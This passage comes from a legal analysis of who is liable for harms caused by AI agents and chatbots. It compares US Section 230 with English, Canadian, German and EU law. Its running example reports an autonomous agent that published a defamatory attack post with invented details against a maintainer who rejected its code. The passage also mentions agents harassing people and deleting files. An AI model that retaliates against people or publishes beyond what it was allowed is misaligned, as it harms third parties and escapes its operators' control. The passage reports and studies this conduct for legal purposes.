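Courts are divided over where Section 230's protection ends. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts let the state sue Meta over allegedly addictive features of Instagram (Lisinski, 2026, *In first ruling of its kind, Mass. high court says Meta not*). The law firm Crowell's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* notes that many other courts disagree. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that the early lawsuits over AI chatbots have mostly depended on design, care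 and ordinary defamation law, with little discussion of Section 230.

Shambaugh's central complaint is that nobody read the draft. Reading drafts is part of a publisher's job, so Section 230 would bar that claim if someone else had supplied the words. He could instead complain that the operator left a combative agent running unattended, which sounds more like a design claim. But the injury would still come from the post's content, and a sceptical judge might treat the two complaints as one. When an agent commits somebody to a sponsorship or deletes a file, the claim usually doesn't depend on publishing anything, so Section 230 hardly matters.

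### AI-written advertisements

In March 2026 a federal judge in California applied the material-contribution test to text written by AI. The claimants in *Bouck v. Meta* had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) describes three tools that the scammers allegedly used. Two arranged or recombined an advertiser's material, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and change images. When a Reuters journalist asked it for an advertisement about earning 10% a week, it added lines such as "steady weekly income with our proven system".

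Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the fraud was entirely the scammers' work. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the scammers had supplied the inspiration, but said Meta had allegedly generated some of the false statements itself. He let claims for negligence and aiding fraud go ahead. Meta also said that software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use that software and could not rely on it to plead ignorance.

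On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar suit that complained only about how Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) covers both rulings and what followed. In June, Seeborg also dismissed *Bouck*, because a federal statute bars most such suits under state law when they concern false statements about securities. The claimants had escaped Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, and the same argument brought their suit under the securities statute.

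*Bouck* is therefore one trial judge's view of unproven allegations. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter disagree with it, arguing that a generative tool should count as neutral because it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers and its output depends on what the user asks for. But the statutory test is who created the information, and a tool that treats all users alike can still create it.

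### One post and four defendants

The Rathbun post looks different depending on who is defending it. These are the likely results of a claim over its words, though no appeals court has decided such a case:

| Defendant | Whose words would the defendant say they were? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, the host | The operator's, or anyone else's | Protected |
| The operator | The model developer's | Probably not protected, except for passages copied from other people |
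| The model's developer | The operator's, or those of the authors of the training data | Probably not protected for invented details |
| The maker of the agent software | The operator's and the model developer's | Probably protected, but more exposed to a claim about design |

### The host

GitHub has the easiest case for protection because it hosted the post and did not write it. Section 230 requires that "another" person or entity supply the words, and the agent is software, which is neither. This should not affect GitHub, because whether a judge attributes the words to the operator or the developer, the source is someone other than GitHub.

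Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, considers a platform's claim to protection strongest when it hosts AI content made elsewhere. That claim is weaker when the platform's own AI writes the answer, as when users of the social network X ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a video is real. GitHub could likewise lose its protection if its own AI tool had written the accusations.

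In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California found that a website did not lose its Section 230 protection by moderating posts with AI, according to Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026).

Under *Zeran*, telling GitHub about the libel would not make it liable. If GitHub promised Shambaugh to take the post down and then failed to, he might have the same kind of claim as the woman in *Barnes*.

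### The operator

The operator was a user of GitHub, and a libel claim treats them as a publisher. The Section 230 defence therefore depends on whether the words came from someone else.

Section 230 protects against liability for content provided by another person or entity, and Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point out in *Where’s the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that AI systems are neither. The Ninth Circuit took the same view of the agent in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, though under the federal computer crime law. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court concluded that the customer who used the agent, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, and that it expressly left tort claims open. If a judge applied that reasoning to Section 230, the person who uses an agent to publish would be the one who supplied the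 words.

The operator has to argue that the company behind the model supplied the post's words. The operator typed none of the post and says they had not read it. The company trained the model and shaped how it writes, and its servers presumably produced every sentence. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a federal court held that Section 230 protected AOL from a libel claim over Matt Drudge's gossip column, even though AOL had paid him $3,000 a month for the column and had advertised it. An operator who buys text from a model company and posts it unread could claim to be in AOL's position. *Bouck* gives this argument some support, because Seeborg treated wording that a customer had merely inspired as the tool company's creation.

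Drudge wrote his column on his own initiative, whereas a model writes nothing until somebody prompts it. The Rathbun operator set the agent going and told it to blog. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a website sold confidential telephone records that it had paid outside researchers to obtain. A federal appeals court held the website responsible for developing that information because it had commissioned the thing that broke the law. The Rathbun operator commissioned a blog, not a libel, so *Accusearch* does not settle the matter, but it shows that Section 230 does not always protect someone who pays others for content.

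The rule in *Batzel* is another difficulty for the operator. A model company sends text back to a customer, who may publish it, edit it or throw it away, so it is hard to say that the company offered this particular attack for publication. The operator could reply that model companies know customers publish the output.

A developer's arguments could also weaken the operator's claim to protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), OpenAI has argued, outside the Section 230 context, that the "content" of a conversation includes both the user's input and ChatGPT's output. A court that agreed could find the operator and the developer jointly responsible for the content, and being responsible "in part" is enough to lose the protection.

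The operator would probably also have to prove the defence, since courts commonly treat Section 230 as a defence that the defendant raises. That means showing which company's model wrote the post, and the Rathbun operator might have to disclose the logs to do it. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has a weaker defence, because no company sent them the text.

The defence is more plausible for an operator whose instructions were unobjectionable. Suppose someone asks an agent to post neutral summaries of local news, and the model falsely adds that a shopkeeper went to prison. The request did not contribute to what made the summary unlawful, so *Dirty World* would favour the operator if the court accepted that the developer was "another" provider.

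If the Rathbun agent had quoted a false claim about Shambaugh from a public forum, *Barrett* would probably protect the operator from liability for the quotation, but it would not protect the operator from liability for new accusations the agent added. California's ban on defendants blaming an AI's autonomy does not change this, because a federal defence prevails over inconsistent state law.

### The model's developer

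A company that runs its model online provides an interactive computer service. Henderson and his co-authors are less sure that a model people download and run offline counts as one.

The best argument for protecting the developer starts from the user's request. Jess Miers, a law professor, argued in 2023 that ChatGPT creates nothing until someone prompts it, and then answers by applying predictive algorithms to information that other people put online. Search engines do something similar. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google result for a man's name seemed to connect him with a case about indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was not responsible, because it had only made automated changes, such as removing spaces, to text from another site. Two trial courts have also protected search engines that suggested embarrassing search terms next to someone's name.

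A model can produce an accusation that no website has contained, whereas Google's snippet came from an existing site. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Gorsuch remarked that AI now "generates poetry, it generates polemics", and that this goes beyond picking, choosing or digesting content and so is not protected. The Rathbun post was a polemic of this kind. Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover AI chatbots.

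Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley think there is no single answer, because the result depends on how a system works:

- A system that only quotes existing sources resembles a search engine and will probably qualify. It can still lose protection by changing the meaning. They describe one that was asked what to do during a seizure and answered with a medical site's list of things not to do.
- A system that retrieves documents and paraphrases them falls in between, because it may add claims that none of the documents made.
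- A model that composes freely is unlikely to qualify for what it makes up. If the company hired people to write examples and refine the answers, it looks even more like an author.

An agent can do all of these in a single post. The Rathbun agent searched for Shambaugh's contributions, described them and added false details. The Fourth Circuit considered a similar problem in *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), a case about background reports. Villanueva explains that Section 230 did not bar the claims because the company's own processing of public records had allegedly produced the errors. By that reasoning, the true records about Shambaugh came from other people, and the mistakes came from whoever was responsible for the processing.

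The people behind an agent could be its developer, its operator or both. Each would claim protection under Section 230 by arguing that the other supplied the words, and a judge could reject both defences.

AI companies have been cautious about testing whether Section 230 protects them. Fortune (2025) reports that Character Technologies did not rely on it in the lawsuit over a teenage user's suicide. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, describes a suit by three Tennessee teenagers against xAI, Grok's developer, that may force a ruling.

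### The maker of the agent software

OpenClaw's contributors did not write the post or build the model. Section 230 covers makers of software that lets people pick, choose, analyse, search or transmit content, and OpenClaw does many of those things. Its default persona file is more like the open comment box on Roommates.com than the site's compulsory questions, since an operator can change or delete it. The case for protection would be weaker if the file told agents to publish damaging claims about anyone who refused them.

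Henderson and his co-authors suggest that Section 230 probably protects a company that hosts another company's model, as Hugging Face does with its chat service, even if it does not protect the model's creator. An agent company such as Shortwave, which runs Tasklet as a commercial service, could make the same argument, but would weaken it by adding instructions that shape what the agent says about people.

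The greater risk for either of them is a claim modelled on *Lemmon*. A claimant could argue that the software should have asked for confirmation before publishing anything. The maker could add that step without reading any posts, just as Snap could have removed its speed filter, so the claim does not obviously treat the maker as a publisher. The claimant would still face negligence law's limits on duties to protect reputation.

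### How early the defence can end a case

Section 230 has been valuable largely because it ends lawsuits before they become expensive. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit weakened that advantage by holding in *California v. Meta* that a defendant whose Section 230 defence fails at the start cannot appeal immediately, because the statute is a defence to liability rather than a right to avoid being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that early dismissal was the whole point of the law. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope expects longer and costlier cases for small services as well as large ones.

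Unlike GitHub, a hobbyist often can't afford to wait for an appeal, so a doubtful defence may be of little use to them even if it would eventually succeed.

### Bills to deny, extend or copy the shield

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 protection from claims against providers of online services when the conduct at issue involved generative AI. That would have settled most of the argument over whether Section 230 protects model developers. The bill did not mention users, so an agent's operator could still have claimed protection as a user. In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

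In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would instead treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective ones. A deployer could also be liable for substantially modifying a system or deliberately misusing it. A court would have to decide whether editing a persona file counts as a substantial modification. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of senators proposed repealing Section 230 entirely after two years, which would also remove GitHub's protection.

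Other proposals would give AI more protection. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, urged Congress in *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) to extend the statute to AI-generated content, arguing that lawsuits would otherwise stifle innovation. Miers now favours a new immunity designed for generative AI. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), she said it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately got around them. The same article quotes Eric Goldman suggesting that the law may come to treat the model and its user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent.

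Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers a conditional immunity, separate from Section 230, when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI to serve a client and the AI makes a mistake. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and keep up to date a model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, and the specification that sets out how the model should behave. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The professional would remain responsible for checking the work, on the theory that a trained person who knows a tool's limits is best placed to catch its errors.

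None of that would help the Rathbun operator, who was not a professional serving a client, or protect the model companies against Shambaugh. But Congress could extend the same logic to operators by protecting those who kept logs, limited the agent's permissions and reviewed posts about named people, and leaving everyone else to the ordinary law. That would reward precautions, whereas *Barrett* protects a user who passes on a libel whether or not they took any.

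The AI LEAD Act, the repeal bill and the RISE Act will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Do the reasons for Section 230 apply to someone running one agent?

The court in *Zeran* relied heavily on the volume of messages online. A service with millions of users cannot check every message, and if each complaint exposed it to liability, it would delete lawful messages to be safe. Prodigy's boards carried about 60,000 messages a day. But the agent MJ Rathbun published only a few blog posts, and its operator could have set it to write fewer.

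Someone who runs 10,000 agents may have as much text to review as a platform does, but they chose how many agents to run, while a platform can't control how much strangers write. A platform also silences someone when it removes a lawful post, whereas an operator who blocks an agent's draft mainly gives up their own text, although readers may lose a useful article.

A better argument for a shield is that, without one, moderating can increase liability. Cox recalls in a 2022 retrospective for the CGO, a research centre at Utah State University, that before Section 230 a platform could avoid open-ended liability only by adopting an "anything goes" policy. Defamation law gives operators a milder form of the same incentive, because the actual malice test favours those who never read their agents' drafts.

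Negligence law, however, encourages operators to read an agent's drafts, because leaving them unread can itself be careless. Where that incentive is too weak, Congress could adopt something much narrower than immunity, such as a rule that a claimant may not use the mere fact of review as evidence of fault. That rule would help an operator who reads every draft and misses an error, but not the operator who wrote "you respond, dont ask me".

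## How would the answer differ outside the United States?

England, Canada and the European Union have no close equivalent of Section 230, and English and Canadian libel claimants do not have to prove fault. To compare the results, suppose Shambaugh and MJ Rathbun's operator both lived in London, then Toronto, then Munich, and the agent published the same post each time.

### England: negligence and harassment

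English courts have not yet decided who counts as the publisher of a libel written by an AI, which Inforrm considers one of the hardest questions in the area. The fullest guidance is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of judges and lawyers chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. The UKJT consulted on a draft until 13 February 2026 and published the final statement in July. The statement does not bind courts and covers only harm that nobody intended. It also excludes the formation of contracts, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, so it offers little help with the Davos sponsorship.

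The UKJT starts from the premise that an AI has no legal personality, so it cannot commit a tort for which someone else could be vicariously liable. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Someone with a "non-delegable" duty, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, can be liable for an AI's failure without having been careless, but a hobbyist owes strangers no duty of that kind.

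An AI agent's autonomy is unlikely to excuse its developer or deployer in England either. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's (UKJT) view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the UKJT also considered in its draft whether an AI that learns new behaviour might break the chain of causation, as an extraordinary natural event can. The UKJT expected courts to be slow to accept this because they prefer to find some person responsible when harm occurs.

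The phrase "of the kind" fits the rule from *The Wagon Mound*, so the operator could not win by showing that nobody could have predicted this exact post. But the UKJT was discussing causation, and a negligence claimant must first establish a duty of care. For economic loss, the claimant must normally show that the defendant took on a responsibility toward them. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer owed a former employee a duty of care when writing a reference. Shambaugh had no comparable relationship with the operator. English negligence law also does not compensate distress on its own unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness.

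A person flooded with messages by an AI agent has a better claim in England than in most American states. Under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, a person is liable for a course of conduct that they know, or ought to know, amounts to harassment. The victim can recover for anxiety as well as financial loss. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), British Gas sent a former customer months of bills and threatening letters for money she did not owe, then argued that a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal let her claim proceed, reasoning that people program computers and that the system was the company's own. An operator who learned that an agent was pestering someone and let it continue would face a similar claim. One attack post would probably not qualify, because a course of conduct against one person requires at least two incidents.

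### England: who published the post?

In its draft, the UKJT divided publishers into "primary" ones, who create a libel, and "secondary" ones, who spread it, and was unsure where someone behind an autonomous AI belonged. Under its final statement, the question is whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Mishcon de Reya says this is more likely if the person reviewed the output before publication or deployed the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the statement makes anyone who manually reviews the output liable as an editor.

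The Rathbun operator did neither, so on a narrow reading, not having looked would help them. An English judgment about a human delegate supports the opposite result. Steve Wood chaired the Bristol branch of the political party UKIP and let his vice-chairman, John Langley, run its Twitter account. According to Kingsley Napley's *Be warned* (2019), Wood had clearly told Langley not to post anything libellous. In May 2015 Langley posted a photograph of a man named Zahir Monir and accused him of grooming children.

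When Monir phoned to complain, Wood ended the call and did nothing. He deleted the tweet on 1 June, while a police officer was on the phone. Nicklin (2018), the judge in *Monir v Wood*, accepted that Wood had not focused on the tweet's exact words before that day, but found that he had understood Monir's complaint and dismissed it. Wood was still liable for the original publication because Langley had acted as his agent. In a passage that the insurer Temple Legal quotes, Nicklin held that when someone delegates publishing, "it is no answer if the agent breaches an instruction" about what not to publish. Inforrm's *Case law Monir v Wood* (2019) reports that Wood was also liable for leaving the tweet up once he knew about it. He had to pay £40,000.

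Shambaugh's lawyer would argue that the Rathbun operator was in Wood's position but had less of an excuse, because Wood had forbidden libel and the operator had told the agent to respond without asking. Since software, unlike Langley, cannot be a legal agent, a judge would have to extend the case by analogy. The extension seems modest. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Nicklin relied on Wood's creation of the account, his continuing control over it and the task he had delegated, and the operator also controlled the project and delegated the blogging. Refusing the extension would also imply that Wood could have escaped liability by giving the account to a chatbot, which would be a strange result.

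*Monir* would be much less useful to a claimant suing the careful operator, whose agent had permission only to submit code. That operator never delegated publishing, so the claimant would have to show that the operator authorised the post in some other way.

### England: defences and serious harm

Once Shambaugh had proved publication, he would not have to show that the operator was careless or that the post was false. The Defamation Act 2013 makes truth a defence, so the operator would have to prove that the accusations were substantially true.

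Not reading the post would hurt the operator here. The defence of honest opinion fails if the defendant did not hold the opinion, and the public interest defence requires a reasonable belief that publishing was in the public interest. Someone who had never seen the post could hardly meet either condition. Whittaker reports that the UKJT similarly concluded that several common defences are unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed. In the United States, by contrast, not having read a statement helps a publisher when a public figure sues.

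Shambaugh's main difficulty would be section 1 of the Act, reproduced in Oxford University Press' *Annotated Statute Defamation Act 2013*. A statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. According to the law firm Wiggin, Nicklin readily inferred serious harm in *Monir* from the gravity of the accusation. An accusation of hypocrisy about software contributions is far less grave. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the Supreme Court also required courts to consider a statement's actual effect on its readers, and many people learned of the Rathbun post from news stories that took Shambaugh's side. His description of the attack as "ineffectual" could defeat an English claim.

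### England: hosts and developers

GitHub would have several defences in England, but each has conditions that Section 230 lacks. Under regulation 19 of *The Electronic Commerce (EC Directive) Regulations 2002*, a host is not liable in damages for information a user stored if the host did not know of anything unlawful, or acted quickly to remove the material once it knew.

Section 5 of the *Defamation Act 2013* protects a website operator that did not post the statement. The claimant can defeat this defence by showing three things:

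- The claimant could not identify the person who posted the statement well enough to sue them.
- The claimant sent the website a notice of complaint.
- The website did not respond as the regulations require.

An anonymous agent operator fits the first condition, so GitHub would have to deal with Shambaugh's complaint. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) point out in *New tech, old law part 2* that the procedure assumes a human "poster" the website can correspond with, and that it is unclear who the poster is when an AI wrote the words. For Rathbun, a sensible court would probably treat the person who ran the account as the poster.

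The same article reports the UKJT's suggestion that even a company that merely licensed its model could become a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. A company that runs a chatbot might have that ability. The model companies behind MJ Rathbun could stop serving the operator, but they could not take down a post on GitHub.

The operator might rely on section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996, which protects people who are not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement. A hobbyist has no publishing business and could deny having written or edited anything. But the defence also requires that the defendant took reasonable care and had no reason to believe they were contributing to a libel. The court would have to decide whether a careful operator would have read the draft, and the operator would have the burden of proof.

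### Canada

Canadian libel law (outside Quebec, which has its own civil code) resembles English law but has no serious harm test. Reingold and colleagues list three elements: the words would lower the claimant's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person, referred to the claimant, and reached someone other than the claimant. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The post named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice, so the parties would mostly argue about publication and defences.

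In Canada, a person can publish a libel by helping someone else publish it. Reingold and colleagues think an operator might do this by giving an agent its role and objectives, or by omitting safeguards. They single out individuals who give an agent rules that make it more likely to disparage people. The operator fits that description if they wrote "Don't stand down", but less clearly if the agent added the line. The article is a law firm's forecast, and the only Canadian decision on AI it cites is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which was not about defamation.

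Canadian judges have also held people responsible for what others post on their pages. In *Pritchard v. Van Nes* (2016), a British Columbia judge held a woman liable for defamatory comments that her friends had left under her Facebook post about a neighbour. She controlled the page and had not deleted the comments.

The operator's lack of care would be relevant to the defence of responsible communication, which the Supreme Court of Canada created in *Grant v. Torstar* (2009). The defence protects publishers, including newspapers and bloggers, who write on a matter of public interest and try diligently to verify the accusation. An operator who had checked nothing could not use it.

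Canada is also more open than most American states to a negligence claim for damage to reputation. In *Young v. Bella* (2006), a Newfoundland student left a footnote out of a term paper, and her professors mistook a textbook passage for a confession that she had abused children and reported her to the child protection authorities. The Supreme Court restored a jury's award of about $840,000 and rejected the argument that only defamation law could compensate her for lost reputation. In *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017), the Court allowed compensation for serious mental injury without proof of a recognised psychiatric illness.

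Shambaugh would still have to show that his relationship with the operator was close enough to justify a duty. In *Young*, the professors' relationship with their student was close enough. The operator's best defense would be that they had never dealt with Shambaugh. He could reply that the operator had sent the agent to deal with maintainers like him. It is uncertain whether that would be enough, but many American courts would dismiss the claim before considering the question.

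### European Union: product liability

EU law harmonises some of the rules on defective products and hosts but leaves most of the law on careless individuals to the member states. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems but does not create private claims for the harm they cause, as SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* explains.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness, and courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss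 of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover reputational harm or financial loss without one of these kinds of damage.

A developer might therefore be liable to the family of someone whom an agent harassed into self-harm, or to a person whose agent deleted years of family photographs. Shambaugh and Heyneman would have no such claim. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects OpenClaw's volunteers. A company that built OpenClaw into a commercial product could still be liable for it.

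The directive binds manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, not ordinary users. A person who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as a manufacturer, but a hobbyist who edits a persona file for personal use does not.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, would go further and shift liability generally from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. Its model is Britain's law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the car is not liable for how the car drives itself. The comparison works for a customer who buys a finished agent with few settings, but it works badly for the Rathbun operator, who could read every draft and chose not to. Compulsory insurance also pays victims of self-driving cars, but no such scheme covers agents.

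### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate directive for fault-based claims in 2022. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive Executive Summary*, the proposal covered damage caused by an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, whatever the system's level of risk. If a claimant proved fault and met certain other conditions, courts would have presumed that the fault caused the output.

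The proposal was more lenient toward people using AI for personal purposes. The presumption would have applied to them only if they had materially interfered with the AI's operating conditions, or had been required and able to set those conditions and failed to do so. Shambaugh could have argued that the persona file and the instruction not to ask were such interference.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The withdrawal would make little difference to Shambaugh, because he would still have had to prove fault under the proposal, and causation is one of the easier parts of his case.

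### Germany: personality rights

German negligence law can protect reputation. Section 823 of the Civil Code makes a person liable for intentionally or negligently injuring another's life, body, health, freedom, property or "other right". Since the 1950s, courts have counted among those other rights a general right of personality, which protects people against false statements that damage their standing. Shambaugh could therefore sue the operator for negligence without facing the American objection that negligence law doesn't cover his kind of loss.

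He could also obtain an injunction without proving fault. In 2024 the regional court in Kiel held a business information website directly responsible after its software wrongly linked a company to a notice of pending deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The website argued that the process was fully automatic, but the court reasoned that the website had chosen to use the software to answer its users' queries. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, falsely claimed that taxpayers' money funded the campaign group Campact. The Munich ruling against Google over its search summaries similarly treats the summaries as Google's own words.

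All three defendants were companies that offered the system to the public, but the reasoning in Kiel still fits an operator who arranged for software to publish without review. A court might expect less care from a hobbyist when deciding on damages. German courts award money for injured feelings only when the violation is serious, and they protect harsh opinions more strongly than false facts. Shambaugh would probably find it easier to get an order to remove the invented details than to get much money.

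Criminal law is less useful because it needs a human offender. *AI liability in defamation Part II* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) recounts how Microsoft's Copilot described the German journalist Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered as a court reporter. German prosecutors declined to act on his complaint because no real person had written the accusations.

### The Digital Services Act

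Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for what their users store. A host loses this protection if it knows that the content is illegal and does not act quickly to remove it. Hosts must offer a way to report illegal content, and a sufficiently clear report can establish that knowledge. They have no general duty to monitor what users post, and they do not lose their protection by checking voluntarily.

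GitHub's liability for the Rathbun post would depend on whether Shambaugh complained to GitHub and how clearly he showed that the details were false. In the United States, Section 230 would protect GitHub either way. Section 230 also protects users, whereas the Act protects only service providers, so a German operator whose agent copied a stranger's false accusation could not invoke Article 6.

### Where the operator is more exposed

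The table compares a claim by a private person over an attack that the operator never read.

| Place | Who is likely to be liable? | What fault must the claimant prove? | Who has a shield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The operator, if running the agent counts as publishing | Negligence about the truth | Hosts, even after a complaint, and users who pass on another person's words |
| England and Wales | The operator, by analogy with *Monir* | None, but the harm must be serious | Hosts that respond properly to complaints, and some others who took reasonable care |
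| Canada | The operator, if setting up the agent counts as helping to publish | None | Hosts and other distributors that did not know of the libel and were not careless |
| Germany | The operator | None for an injunction, negligence for damages | Hosts that remove illegal content once they know of it |

The operator faces the greatest risk of liability in Canada, where Shambaugh would need to prove neither fault nor serious harm. The risk is nearly as high in England if the attack does serious harm. American law protects the operator more, mainly because the First Amendment requires libel claimants to prove fault, which leaves some false accusations without a remedy. Legal costs add to the difference, because the losing side in England, Canada and Germany usually pays much of the winner's costs, which could exceed the damages in a case like this one.

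These differences would have little effect on an operator who lives in the United States. English courts hear libel claims against most defendants from abroad only if England is clearly the most appropriate place to sue. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts may not enforce a foreign libel judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost in an American court. An operator with assets in London or Toronto could still lose them to a judgment there.
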